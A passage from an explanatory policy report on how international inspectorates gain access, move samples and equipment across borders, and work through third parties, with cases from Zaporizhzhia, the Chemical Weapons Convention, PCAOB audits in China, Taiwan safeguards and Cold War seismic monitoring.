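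The IAEA tries to work in a place without recognising whoever controls it, as it also does with safeguards in Taiwan. This is harder at Zaporizhzhia because armed forces on both sides can make a route unsafe. It was the only one of Ukraine's five nuclear sites where the journey required guarantees from both armies. The IAEA changed its teams on schedule at the other four in the spring of 2025, but the next change at Zaporizhzhia was late again.

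The dispute returned in August 2026, when Grossi planned to visit the plant. *Russia accuses Ukraine of disrupting IAEA chief’s Zaporizhzhia plant visit* (Teslova, 2026) reports Russia's claim that Ukraine had refused to guarantee Grossi's safety if he came through Russian territory. According to TASS's *IAEA Director General Grossi’s visit to Zaporozhye plant delayed*, the plant's Russian director also said the visit was not going ahead because of safety concerns.

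Both accounts are Russian, and Ukraine had not yet commented when Russia made the accusation. UNN's *Sybiga discussed nuclear risks at the Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Power Plant* reports that a few days later Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, praised Grossi's work and said they had agreed to coordinate on the basis of "unwavering respect for Ukraine's sovereignty". His statement is consistent with an objection to the route, but it does not confirm that Ukraine withheld a guarantee.

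If both sides' accusations are true, each has used safety guarantees to promote its preferred route. Ukraine has the better legal case, because the General Assembly and the IAEA's board have rejected Russia's claim to the plant. But the legal dispute was only part of the reason the team was stranded in 2025. Fighting stopped the February journey after both governments had approved it, and Ukraine says Russia then held out for a route that suited its claim.

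The IAEA has kept staff at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. Its 37th team, of four people, arrived in November 2026 under the protection of Russian forces, according to TASS's *Regular rotation of IAEA inspectors takes place at Zaporozhye NPP*. The 27th team arrived in March 2025, so the agency has since changed teams about every two months, roughly half as often as before.

A written statement that no route affects either side's claim to the territory might make it easier for Ukraine to tolerate an occasional journey through Russia. Ukraine would still have reason to object if such journeys became routine, and the agency would still need both armies to hold their fire while its cars were on the road.

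## What evidence, equipment and knowledge may cross the border?

Inspectors who reach a site may still be unable to bring in their instruments or send out what they collect. The United States lets OPCW inspectors take samples at American chemical plants but forbids sending those samples abroad for analysis.

### The American ban on sending samples abroad

In April 1997, the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention on the condition that no American sample go to a foreign laboratory. President Clinton certified to Congress that none would, and Congress wrote the ban into the 1998 act that carries out the treaty. The text, in the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, contains no waiver.

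The same section of the act bars inspectors from seeing pricing, research and personnel data, among other records, unless the treaty requires access to them. The ban on sending samples abroad applies whatever the treaty requires.

The US ban on sending samples abroad for analysis was meant to protect national security and companies' confidential information, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2003). An official of the American Chemistry Council, a trade group, argued that analysing a sample could show competitors what a product contained and how it was made. A sample from a military site could also reveal an explosive or a fuel unrelated to chemical weapons.

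In *Verifying the Chemical Weapons Ban* (2007), the chemical weapons specialist Jonathan Tucker thought the industry's fear of leaks was exaggerated, because the OPCW had handled vast amounts of confidential information without a significant breach. But inspectors had taken very few samples at commercial plants by then, so the OPCW's record showed mainly that it could protect documents.

### When a sample needs an outside laboratory

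The Chemical Weapons Convention makes on-site analysis of samples the preferred option. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), a Commerce Department guide for American companies, describes how samples are handled. The company decides who draws the sample, and the inspectors divide it into eight parts. They use two for tests at the plant and reserve four for outside laboratories. American officials keep one, and both sides hold the last jointly.

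At the plant, the inspectors use a portable instrument that separates the chemicals in a sample and identifies each one by the pattern of fragments it breaks into. The instrument can detect the chemicals on the treaty's lists at concentrations as low as 1 to 10 parts per million, but it cannot measure how much of each chemical is present. To protect trade secrets, its software compares the sample with a library of known chemicals and shows the inspectors only the matches.

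According to Tucker, the library held about 2,000 listed chemicals and their breakdown products. The software would not display unlisted chemicals, so a country that wanted to cheat would have good reason to make one.

If tests at the plant leave doubt, the treaty requires analysis by at least two designated laboratories. The OPCW certifies these national laboratories, which must keep passing its proficiency tests. They normally work without the restrictive software, use several techniques and can identify much smaller traces. The American ban therefore does not affect most inspections, but it applies in the difficult cases, where independent analysis is most valuable.

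### Does the ban break the treaty?

The treaty does not require the two laboratories that analyse a sample to be in different countries. In 2006 the United States had exactly two designated laboratories, an Army laboratory at Edgewood in Maryland and one at Livermore in California, so it could obey both the treaty and its own law. If either had failed a proficiency test and lost its designation, there would have been no lawful way to complete the analysis.

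The Chemical Weapons Convention does not allow reservations to its articles, but it allows them to its annexes, which contain the sampling rules, unless they are "incompatible with its object and purpose", as quoted in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997). The United States can argue that its ban on sending samples abroad is compatible because inspectors can still get their two analyses. Critics can reply that a country under suspicion should not be able to insist that its own government's laboratories do all the analysis.

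The OPCW can reduce this problem by adding control samples, whose contents it knows, without telling the laboratory which samples are real. A laboratory that tried to hide a chemical would risk giving a wrong answer about a control. Even so, Tucker argued that a finding would be much more credible if laboratories in different countries confirmed it.

Foreign chemists could also travel to the American laboratories, since the ban restricts the movement of samples, not people. But the 2025 restriction on visitors to weapons laboratories could keep Chinese and Russian chemists out of Livermore.

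### Other countries' bans

Amy Smithson's *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1998) warned that other countries would exploit any exception the United States made for itself. She expected inspectors to need outside laboratories only rarely, but thought their results could be crucial in showing whether a country had cheated.

India passed its own ban two years later. *The Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000* (Union of India, 2000) forbids sending an inspector's sample to "any laboratory situated outside the territory of India". It also lets the government refuse an inspection of a chemical weapons production facility on grounds of national security or economic interest. The American act had already given the President a similar power on security grounds, although the treaty does not provide for refusals.

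Tucker described India as one of several countries that had followed the American example in banning the removal of samples from their territory. The timing and similar wording of India's ban support him, but India also had a large chemical industry to protect and might have passed a ban anyway. Whatever India's reasons, the United States would now find it hard to object if India refused to let a suspicious sample leave the country.

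There is no well-known case of either ban spoiling an inspection. But no country has requested a challenge inspection, the treaty's procedure for investigating a suspected violation at short notice, and that is where the bans would probably cause the most difficulty.

### What the laboratory network can do

The Salisbury poisoning of March 2018 showed how useful the OPCW's laboratories are when a country lets samples leave. A nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in Britain, and his daughter. Britain's defence laboratory identified it as a novichok, one of a family of agents that Soviet chemists had developed. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement.

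Britain invited the OPCW, whose team collected its own samples. Four designated laboratories analysed them and confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical. Russia's foreign minister then claimed that a Swiss laboratory had found traces of BZ, a different agent. The OPCW explained that it had put a BZ precursor into a control sample to check the laboratories' work. Russia still rejected the conclusion, but other governments no longer had to rely on Britain alone to identify the chemical.

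The OPCW's network of designated laboratories can make a ban on exporting samples less harmful only in a country that has at least two of them. About 20 of the OPCW's 193 members have any. If every member copied the American law, most could not provide a sample for off-site analysis without breaking their own law.

### How American inspectors gained access to Chinese audit records

Financial regulators faced a similar problem in China and gained access without a treaty. Since 2002, US law has required the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the firms, including foreign ones, that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. Its inspectors read the auditors' working papers, which record what the auditors checked and what they found.

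China said that audit working papers could contain state secrets and restricted their transfer abroad. Its 2019 securities law also barred foreign regulators from collecting evidence in China on their own, and barred companies from giving them documents without official approval. The US audit regulator, the PCAOB, had signed an agreement with Chinese regulators in 2013 on sharing documents for investigations, but this did not lead to regular inspections.

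In April 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, disclosed that employees had invented about $300 million in sales. That December, Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. The Act required the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, to ban trading in a company's shares if the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) could not inspect the company's auditor for three years in a row. The PCAOB reported in December 2021 that it could not inspect audit firms in mainland China or Hong Kong, so the first bans could have come in 2024.

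On 26 August 2022 the PCAOB signed a protocol with China's securities regulator and finance ministry. The PCAOB alone would choose which firms and audits to inspect. Its staff could see complete working papers, keep the information they needed and interview anyone involved in an audit. They could read some material, such as personal data, but not copy it.

More than 30 PCAOB staff worked in Hong Kong for nine weeks between September and November 2022. They inspected KPMG's firm in mainland China and PwC's firm in Hong Kong, and examined four audits at each. In all four KPMG audits and three of the four PwC audits, they found that the auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions. The PCAOB said high deficiency rates were not unusual in a country's first inspections.

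In December 2022 the PCAOB withdrew its finding against China, which removed the immediate threat of trading bans. The same month, Congress shortened the period before a future ban from three years to two. Inspections continued in 2023, and that November the PCAOB fined PwC's firms in mainland China and Hong Kong a total of $7 million because staff had shared answers to internal training tests. The PCAOB does not appear to have issued a new finding against China since then, but it can do so if China obstructs its work.

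### Can a commercial threat replace a treaty?

The contrast between the 2013 agreement and the 2022 protocol suggests that the threat of delisting mattered. More than 200 Chinese companies were listed in the United States and stood to lose access to American investors. The law gave the SEC no discretion to spare them, which made the threat more credible.

The arrangement helped China compromise because each government could present the same protocol as consistent with its own law. The inspections took place in Hong Kong, and Chinese regulators said that they would pass documents to the Americans and assist with interviews. American officials emphasised that they were free to choose which audits to inspect and could see complete audit papers.

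China may also have reduced what it had to reveal. Two weeks before the signing, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Their records were among those China was most likely to consider sensitive. It is hard to know whether China would have accepted the protocol if the companies had stayed.

Weapons inspectors could rarely use the threat of delisting to gain access, because a military plant has no stock-market listing to lose. Even a commercial company can avoid inspection by giving up the foreign market, which its government might accept if it values its secrets more. The delisting law also gave China no right to inspect American auditors, whereas a treaty can give each side similar rights and a reason to keep allowing visits.

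The country making the threat must also accept some of the cost. American investors owned shares in the Chinese companies and would have lost money if trading had stopped. A commercial threat is most useful when a company wants access to a market and the inspectors need only that company's records.

### What inspectors may carry out of the United States

Export controls can stop an American manufacturer from supplying an inspectorate, even one that the United States supports. The Commerce Department partly addresses this through licence exceptions, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exceptions* defines as authorisations to export, under stated conditions, items that would otherwise need a licence.

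The exception for inspectorates is section 740.11 of the export regulations. As of June 2026, the eCFR's *Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention* has separate paragraphs for nuclear and chemical inspections.

The nuclear paragraph covers goods and software for the IAEA and for Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate. A manufacturer can send a camera to the IAEA in Vienna, or to its offices in Toronto or Tokyo. The agency can then take the camera to any country for safeguards work, provided it keeps control of it and returns it when it is no longer needed. The paragraph also waives a restriction on exports for certain nuclear activities, which would otherwise affect the plants that the IAEA inspects.

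Exporters cannot use the exception for anything on the Commerce Department's Very Sensitive List or for certain encryption products, although another exception may cover the encryption. They can use it to send items on the less restrictive Sensitive List only to a group of close American partners. The group includes Austria but not Kazakhstan, so the IAEA could receive such an item in Vienna without a licence but still need one to use it at a Kazakh plant.

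The chemical paragraph covers goods and software sent to the OPCW in The Hague, and the technology needed to operate, maintain and repair them. It also covers technical knowledge that inspectors gain in training or at a site. It excludes samples collected in the United States, so the ban on sending them abroad still applies.

Both paragraphs still restrict some employees by nationality. If an inspectorate uses American components supplied under the exception to build a computer that exceeds a set performance level, its Iranian and North Korean employees need separate permission to use it, even remotely.

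### When a conversation counts as an export

US rules treat a deemed export as an export to the country where the person receiving the technology most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. Permanent residents of the United States are exempt. A deemed export can happen through a document, a conversation or a look at the equipment.

Suppose a company in Ohio invites inspectors to a training course on a chemical detector it makes. An engineer explains how the company makes the detector's sensor, and that knowledge is controlled technology. If a South Korean and a Chinese inspector are in the room, the explanation counts as an export to both countries. The company might need a licence only for the Chinese inspector, and without one it would have to send him out or stop the lesson.

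The OPCW paragraph largely removes this difficulty for chemical inspectors. It expressly allows the release of controlled technology for training. It also covers what foreign inspectors see and hear at inspection sites, and knowledge that inspectors gained in the United States and later use abroad.

The IAEA paragraph mentions only goods and software. A separate exception lets exporters provide the minimum technology needed to install, operate and repair equipment they have lawfully supplied, so routine training on an IAEA camera should not require a licence. But an inspector who needs to know how an American company designed the camera, perhaps to check whether someone could tamper with it, may need one.

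### Limits on sharing research and intelligence

The Senate's conditions for the chemical weapons treaty also restrict what the American government can give the OPCW. Under the text printed by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, the United States may not begin new research mainly intended to improve the OPCW's inspections, or share the results of earlier research, until it and the OPCW agree on how to divide the costs. The condition covers detection equipment and the training of inspectors. American agencies may still develop the same technology for their own monitoring.

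Another condition restricts the sharing of intelligence, which a country may need to show inspectors where to look. Officials must remove anything that could reveal a source or method, and the intelligence agencies must approve each release. The head of intelligence can waive these requirements in a particular case by certifying to Congress that sharing the information is vital to national security. The condition helps American agencies protect their sources, but it could delay a request to investigate a site from which a country might quickly remove evidence.

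### Permission to do business in a sanctioned country

Sanctions may prevent an inspector from paying a driver in a country even when the inspector has permission to take a detector there. The Treasury Department, which administers most American sanctions, solves this problem with general licences, which anyone who meets their terms can use without applying.

In December 2022 the Treasury added general licences for international organisations to many of its sanctions programmes. They cover the official business of the United Nations, its specialised agencies and its "related organisations", which include the IAEA, the OPCW and the CTBTO. They also name several other bodies, such as the International Committee of the Red Cross. Employees, contractors and grant recipients can use the licences when acting for one of these organisations. Separate rules on Iran include an older licence that names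 the IAEA.

These licences allow a bank to process an inspector's payments but do not require it to. A bank may still refuse if checking a payment would cost more than the bank could earn from it. A Treasury licence also does not replace a Commerce Department export licence, so the inspectorate may need to satisfy two sets of rules for the same trip.

### The Syria waiver of 2013

In August 2013, a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. Syria agreed the next month to give up its chemical weapons, and the OPCW prepared to send inspectors into the civil war. The inspectors needed protective equipment, some of which was on the US arms list. The Commerce Department's export exception did not cover those items, and the Arms Export Control Act prohibited sending them to Syria because the country had been on the US list of state sponsors of terrorism since 1979.

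The Act allowed the President to waive the prohibition if he found a transaction essential to national security and informed Congress 15 days beforehand. On 16 September, President Obama signed a waiver that let the government provide or license protective equipment for the OPCW and other international organisations working in Syria. The waiver also covered medical and protective help for aid groups that supported Syrian health workers, and protective equipment and training for selected members of the Syrian opposition.

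The first OPCW team reached Damascus on 1 October. The waiver was much quicker than the one for Yongbyon because it did not need a new law. But it combined help for neutral inspectors with help for one side in the war, which gave Syria's government a possible reason to question the inspectors' independence.

The Senate's conditions also limited the aid that the United States could give under the treaty. The treaty lets members help one another defend against chemical attack, but the U.S. Congress had received a promise that governments ineligible for certain American aid would get only antidotes and medical treatment. The United States could therefore equip the OPCW's inspectors but could not use that part of the treaty to supply protective suits to the Syrian government.

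The United States has since loosened its trade rules for Syria. Lexaris' *15 CFR Part 740* lists a "Syria Peace and Prosperity" exception in the 2026 export regulations. The exception covers ordinary goods with few controls, so inspectors would still need other permission for sensitive equipment.

### An inspectorate that the rules do not name

The next table shows how existing American rules would affect a new intergovernmental inspectorate with China and Russia among its members.

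| Rule | Who can use it | Could the new inspectorate use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear inspection paragraph | IAEA and Euratom | No |
| Chemical inspection paragraph | OPCW | No |
| Cooperating governments paragraph | Listed governments, NATO, and civil organisations made up only of listed governments | No, because of its Chinese and Russian members |
| US government paragraph | American agencies and some of their contractors | Only through an authorised American programme |
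| Treasury's 2022 licences | The UN, its related organisations and other named bodies | Only if it joined one of these groups |

According to the eCFR, the United Nations and the World Bank do not qualify as cooperating governments, because some of their members are not on the list. A new inspectorate would also fail to qualify unless it admitted only partners of the United States, and that restriction would make it much less useful for checking other countries.

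An American agency could send equipment as part of a programme with the inspectorate if the programme had a legal basis. A private contractor would also need written authorisation from the agency, listing the items, the recipients and any limits on sharing technology. This arrangement would suit a planned delivery of cameras better than an urgent request for a replacement part.

The inspectorate might also use exceptions unrelated to inspections, such as those for temporary exports. Otherwise, its suppliers would have to apply for a licence to send any item that required one for the destination country. They might also need licences to train inspectors from certain countries, even if the equipment never left the United States. Many ordinary items, such as office computers, would need no licence for most destinations.

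The Treasury's licences cover the CTBTO because of its relationship with the United Nations, but the export licence exception in section 740.11 has no paragraph for its inspections. A supplier of controlled equipment for one of its practice inspections must therefore find another exception or apply for a licence.

A new inspectorate could seek a formal relationship with the United Nations to gain the same protection from sanctions. But that might make it an "affiliated organization" under the 1994 law on Palestinian membership, which would put its American funding at risk. The Treasury could instead protect the inspectorate by naming it in its licences, as it does the Red Cross. The Commerce Department could add a paragraph to its regulations modelled on the one for the OPCW, including the clauses on training and conversation. Both departments can make these changes without a new act of Congress,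 but only Congress can repeal the ban on sending samples abroad.

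## Who can stand in when governments cannot deal with each other?

The United States has had no diplomatic relations with Taiwan since 1979, and the IAEA does not count the island as a state. Yet IAEA inspectors spent 108 person-days there between July 2024 and June 2025, according to *Nuclear Safeguards Implementation in Taiwan*, a record kept by Taiwan's Nuclear Safety Commission. They work under an agreement in which the United States is the go-between. In other disputes, an environmental group, a private foundation and a research institute have each taken on work that governments could not or would not do together.

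### A third state: the United States in Taiwan

Taiwan's government, which calls itself the Republic of China, lost China's seat at the United Nations to Beijing in October 1971, and the IAEA followed the UN in December. A few days before the IAEA acted, it signed a three-way safeguards agreement with Taiwan and the United States, which its board had approved in February. The agency could therefore keep inspecting under an existing agreement, without signing a new one with a government it no longer recognised.

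*The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to a Bilateral Agreement* (IAEA, 1972), usually called INFCIRC/158, builds on a 1955 agreement between the United States and Taiwan. Under the 1955 agreement, the United States supplied Taiwan with nuclear equipment and material for peaceful use and could check how Taiwan used them. When an American shipment arrives, the two governments notify the IAEA, which has 30 days to list the items or explain that it cannot inspect them. While an item is listed, the IAEA inspects it and the United States suspends its own right to do so. Plutonium made in a listed reactor is also listed.

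If the agency can no longer inspect an item, the item comes off the list, the United States regains its right to inspect it, and the agency may tell the United States what it knows. American inspectors could then replace the agency's, so Beijing would gain little by pressing the agency to leave Taiwan.

The three-party agreement lasts as long as the American cooperation agreement with Taiwan, or any successor to it. When Washington recognised Beijing in 1979, Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act, which kept existing agreements with Taiwan in force. Any party can leave on six months' notice, but the IAEA's checks on plutonium and similar material continue until the IAEA ends them. A separate agreement, announced in the IAEA's *The Text of a Safeguards Agreement Between the Agency and the Republic* (1969), covers a research reactor that Canada supplied.

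The IAEA handles the question of Taiwan's status in footnotes. *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) counts 191 states with safeguards agreements and adds "And Taiwan, China" in a footnote. The agency states in the next footnote that the report's wording implies no opinion about the legal status of any territory.

Taiwan accepted the Additional Protocol's wider inspection rights in 1998 through an exchange of letters between its regulator and the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to the Nuclear Safety Commission's *IAEA*. Since 1995, Taiwan has also kept a nuclear expert at its unofficial office in Austria to deal with the agency.

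Under the 1971 agreement each party bears its own costs, but the IAEA is now reimbursed for its safeguards work in Taiwan. *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (2019) records that the reimbursement came through "contributions to the Regular Budget", without naming the payer. The IAEA's 2025 budget includes about €1.6 million in expected "Amounts Recoverable Under Safeguards Agreements", but does not identify the source. Taiwan is the most likely source, because it is not a member and pays no dues. If the whole sum is for Taiwan, its inspections cost about as much as Sweden's did in 2018.

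The visits look much like those in any country with nuclear power. Inspectors count fuel at the power stations, watch it go into dry storage, and visit a university and the national research institute. On 2 May 2025 they also checked the design of the old Canadian research reactor, which has not run since 1988.

### How Taiwan's weapons research came to light

That reactor was part of a weapons programme. Taipei Times (1999), citing research by David Albright and Corey Gay, reported that Taiwan began work in 1969 on reactor fuel, a plutonium laboratory and a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used fuel. The CIA concluded in 1974 that Taiwan was running its nuclear programme "with a weapon option clearly in mind". Taiwan's regulator replied in 1999 that one of the laboratories could have produced only about 15 grams of plutonium a year. The IAEA's rule of thumb is that a bomb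 needs about 8 kilograms.

After American diplomats protested in the summer of 1976, Taiwan promised to give up all reprocessing work. Within months, an American inspection team and an IAEA inspector found suspicious activities at Taiwan's Institute for Nuclear Energy Research, according to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s*. The State Department demanded that the institute redirect its research towards producing power, and Premier Chiang Ching-kuo agreed in April 1977. In 1978 the American team found signs of a secret uranium enrichment programme, and Washington protested again.

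The last discovery came from Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of a military research institute, who had been informing the CIA. The agency took him and his family to the United States in January 1988. Chiang, by then president, died the same month, and the Reagan administration used the change of leader to press his successor, Lee Teng-hui, for cooperation, ABC 17 News reports. By March, Taiwan had stopped building a secret plant that could have separated plutonium, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988), and had shut the reactor. American experts then came to disable the reactor.

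Nobody outside Taiwan can say with confidence how far the programme had got. Hau Pei-tsun, a former chief of the general staff, told the Taipei Times (2000) that Taiwan never tested a device but had simulated tests on a computer. Lo and Chung report in *Defector reveals mini-nuke project against China* that Chang later said Taiwan planned to carry small nuclear weapons in the spare fuel tanks of fighter jets. Both men had reasons to present the programme as serious. Hau was proud of his researchers' work, and Chang wanted to justify his defection.

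The agency's inspectors helped expose the 1977 work, but the agreement gave them access only to items on a list, and a government would not list a secret plant. To find such a plant in the 1980s, the agency would have needed an informant or the right to inspect undeclared sites. It obtained that right only in 1998.

American pressure ended the programme each time because Taiwan relied on the United States for reactor fuel, weapons and protection against China. A third state with less influence could have signed the same agreement and received the same promises, and Taiwan might then have completed the plant. Even the United States had to intervene four times in 12 years because Taiwan did not keep its earlier promises.

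The 1998 letters have made the inspections more useful. For 2018, the agency concluded that all nuclear material in Taiwan had remained in peaceful use. This is the agency's strongest finding, and only 70 states received it that year.

### A private scientific body: seismometers in Kazakhstan

In 1986 the American and Soviet governments disagreed about whether anyone could verify a complete ban on nuclear tests. The Soviet Union had stopped testing in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration wanted to keep testing and argued, among other things, that the Soviet Union might cheat. It had little reason to negotiate an experiment that could show a ban was verifiable.

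On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around the main nuclear test site in each country. The academy was a state body, and the Communist Party leadership approved the project, put the academy's vice-president, Yevgeny Velikhov, in charge, and told the party's propaganda department to publicise it. No US government body gave the NRDC any authority. The group consulted the State Department and offered to hand the project over to the government, according to the NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986).

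In early July, American seismologists installed about a dozen instruments in the hills near the Semipalatinsk test site. This was the first Western monitoring station at a Soviet test site, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986). By autumn they were recording at three places, Karkaralinsk, Bayanaul and Karasu. The next step was to put more sensitive instruments at the bottom of 300-foot boreholes, away from wind and traffic. The NRDC expected these to detect explosions at the test site as small as a few tons of TNT. The limit in the unratified Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 was 150,000 tons.

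The NRDC estimated its own costs at $2.4 million for the first year. It hired the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California to install and run the stations, and the Soviet side built the permanent ones.

### What the instruments measured

Seismologists estimate the size of an explosion from the strength of its seismic waves, which also depends on the rock the waves pass through. The hot, broken rock under Nevada absorbs more of the energy than the old, hard rock of eastern Kazakhstan. An analyst who applied a formula based on Nevada would therefore overestimate Soviet explosions and might wrongly conclude that the Soviet Union had broken the 150,000-ton limit. The difference mattered in the 1980s because the Reagan administration had accused the Soviet Union of probable violations.

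Until the stations opened, Western scientists had to study Kazakhstan mostly from instruments in Iran, Afghanistan and India. Seismic waves travelling to those countries cross active mountain belts that distort them. Although the US government would not sponsor the stations, its National Science Foundation funded analysis of the new recordings and described them as "a unique seismological dataset", according to a grant record on Grantome.

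The scientists also measured background ground noise, which determines how small an explosion a station can detect. In September 1987, 14 Americans and their Soviet colleagues set off three large chemical explosions near the test site. Because they knew the size and position of each blast, they could check how well the stations detected it and how the seismic waves faded with distance.

When the Soviet authorities resumed nuclear testing in February 1987, they required the Americans to switch off the stations' instruments during each test. The project could therefore show how well a network would work under a test ban, but it could not record Soviet tests directly to settle the argument about their size.

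### The visit that Soviet scientists could not make

Under the agreement, the Soviet side was to have the same access in Nevada. In July 1986 the NRDC's Thomas Cochran expected a Soviet team there by November, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site*. The team came to the United States in November to help choose the sites, but its visas did not allow it to see any of them.

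The administration would let the seismologists visit the proposed sites only if they also watched an American nuclear test and a demonstration of CORRTEX, a device that measures an explosion from close by. Technicians lower a cable into a hole near the bomb, and the expanding shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up. How fast the cable shortens shows how powerful the explosion was.

The administration wanted the Soviet government to accept CORRTEX as the basis for ratifying the 1974 treaty, so the NRDC believed the administration was using the visas to advance that plan. The Soviet side replied that seismologists on a private exchange were the wrong people to judge the device.

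The NRDC said it could carry out the whole project even if no Soviet scientist ever saw the Nevada stations. Americans would choose the sites, run the equipment and send the readings to Moscow by computer link. That would have been enough for research, but under a real treaty the Soviet government would have had to trust instruments that only Americans had handled. The visa condition thus spoiled the part of the experiment that mattered most to the Soviet side, although it did not prevent any data collection.

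### Did the seismic project change policy?

On 8 August 1986, about a month after the project installed its first instruments, the House of Representatives voted to cut off funding for one year for all but the smallest American nuclear tests. This was the first binding test moratorium the House had adopted. The NRDC, which had briefed members of Congress, credited the project with persuading key moderates that Soviet attitudes to inspection were changing. The group had an obvious interest in that interpretation, and the Soviet pause in testing must also have influenced the vote. The measure did not become law because House and Senate negotiators dropped it in October, just before Reagan met Mikhail Gorbachev in Iceland.

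In 1988 the two governments each measured one nuclear explosion at the other's test site, using both CORRTEX and seismic instruments. They agreed on new verification rules for the 1974 treaty and ratified it in 1990. The new rules included CORRTEX, so the administration got much of what it had asked for in 1986. The United States continued testing until 1992.

In a study of these talks, van der Vink and Paine argue that opponents of a test ban had exaggerated the uncertainty of seismic measurements and then presented it as a fatal flaw. Paine worked for the NRDC for many years, so he was not neutral, but the later negotiations support part of the argument. Once both governments wanted an agreement, they solved the technical problems in a couple of years. The private stations had shown that foreigners could work beside a Soviet test site, which made it harder to claim that Moscow would never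 allow it.

### A private donor: the uranium at Vinca

Before dawn on 22 August 2002, a truck carrying 48 kilograms of highly enriched uranium left the Vinca Institute of Nuclear Sciences, near Belgrade. The technicians who had loaded the truck the previous afternoon spent the night in a nearby building under heavy security, forbidden to contact their families (Bleek 2003). An aircraft then took the uranium to Russia.

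The uranium was enough for about two and a half bombs, and it was unusually easy to steal. RFE/RL (2002) reported that the fuel had never been in a working reactor, so it gave off little radiation and a thief could have carried it without special protection.

In return for giving up the fresh uranium, Yugoslavia wanted help with the institute's 2.4 tons of highly radioactive spent fuel and with dismantling its old reactor. The US government wanted the uranium out but found that it had no authority to pay for the other work. It asked the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a foundation set up by the media owner Ted Turner and the former senator Sam Nunn, to contribute, and NTI committed up to $5 million (NTI, 2002).

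The State Department said it had spent about $2 million on the removal, according to the Arms Control Association's *International Operation Removes Uranium From Serbia*. Congress had provided the money for purposes that included removing bomb material, but treating radioactive waste and dismantling a civilian reactor probably looked too much like environmental work. The law did not forbid the clean-up, so officials had no prohibition to waive.

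A Department of Energy team monitored the operation at Vinca, and other department staff checked the fuel when it arrived in Russia. NTI did no inspections itself, but its money made the work possible because it led Yugoslavia to give up the uranium. In the Los Angeles Times' *A Nuclear Weapon Just Waiting to Happen*, the nuclear security specialist Matthew Bunn described the clean-up as "crucial to sealing the deal".

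The whole clean-up cost many times the $5 million that NTI pledged. The spent fuel did not leave for Russia until late 2010, and by then governments were paying most of the cost.

Private money was also slow to arrange. The negotiations took more than a year, while the uranium sat in a poorly guarded building. In *Global Cleanout*, a report published by NTI, Bleek (2004) counted dozens of insecure civilian research centres around the world that held material usable in bombs. Bunn thought a government programme costing about $50 million a year could deal with the worst of them within a few years, but a foundation could hardly pay that much, ten times its Vinca pledge, every year.

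Congress later gave the Department of Energy more freedom to fund nonproliferation projects outside the former Soviet Union. Under a provision in the U.S. Code, the department can pay for a project that Congress has not authorised if the President finds that it addresses an urgent threat or a rare opportunity, that the department is the best agency for the job, and that the project will take only a short time. The flight from Belgrade would probably have qualified, but the eight years of work on spent fuel would not have, so a future project like Vinca might still need a donor.

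### A neutral institute: scientists near Vienna

The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) opened outside Vienna in 1972 so that scientists from the Western and Soviet blocs could work together on non-military problems such as energy, health and the environment. Its members are scientific organisations, but governments provide most of the money. Austria was neutral in the Cold War, and both sides accepted it as a host. Hong Kong later played a somewhat similar role for American audit inspectors and Chinese officials.

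The Reagan administration ended the American contribution in 1982, though the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *International Institute of Applied Systems Analysis* gives the year as 1983. The contribution was $2.3 million a year, the same as the Soviet Union's. The administration also withdrew the National Academy of Sciences from membership and persuaded Britain to leave, according to Meadows, an American environmental scientist who supported the institute. Officials worried that Soviet staff could use the institute to collect Western technology.

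No law barred private Americans from membership in the institute. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences, an independent society of scholars, took over the American membership and raised private money to support it for about a decade. This kept American and Soviet scientists in the same institute through the worst years of the late Cold War.

Some government money also returned to the institute. The State Department's *NSC Review of NSF Grant to the International Institute for Applied Systems* (1986) shows that by March 1986 the White House was requiring the National Science Foundation to send any proposed grant for the institute to the National Security Council for review. This worked like a waiver that officials had to request for each grant. In December 1989 President George H. W. Bush decided that the institute deserved continued American support, according to a grant record on Grantome,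 and full funding resumed in 1992.

The institute's work on acid rain came closest to verification. From the early 1980s its scientists built a computer model that calculated how much of each European country's sulphur pollution fell on its neighbours. Governments used the model to negotiate a 1994 agreement on cutting emissions. Both blocs could accept its results more easily because their own scientists had helped build it and could examine its assumptions.

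The institute, however, relied on data that its members chose to provide and did not carry out inspections. Its founders had kept military subjects off the agenda, and its neutrality depended partly on avoiding these subjects, which weapons inspectors have to investigate. If it had tried to study missile factories or test sites, either superpower could have withheld the data or left.

### The four arrangements side by side

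| | Taiwan | Seismic stations | Vinca | IIASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gave authority | Taiwan, the United States and the IAEA, by treaty | Soviet leadership; no US agency | The governments involved | Member scientific organisations |
| Who paid | The IAEA, with reimbursement, probably from Taiwan | NRDC and the Soviet side | State Department and NTI, then other governments | Members; private American donors from the 1980s until 1992 |
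| Main result | More than 50 years of inspections | New data from beside a Soviet test site | Removal of 48 kg of bomb material | Continued contact and shared models |
| Main limit | Missed the secret plutonium plant | No recording of Soviet tests; no Soviet visit to the Nevada sites | Too little money for the full clean-up | No inspections or military subjects |

### To whom does a private body answer?

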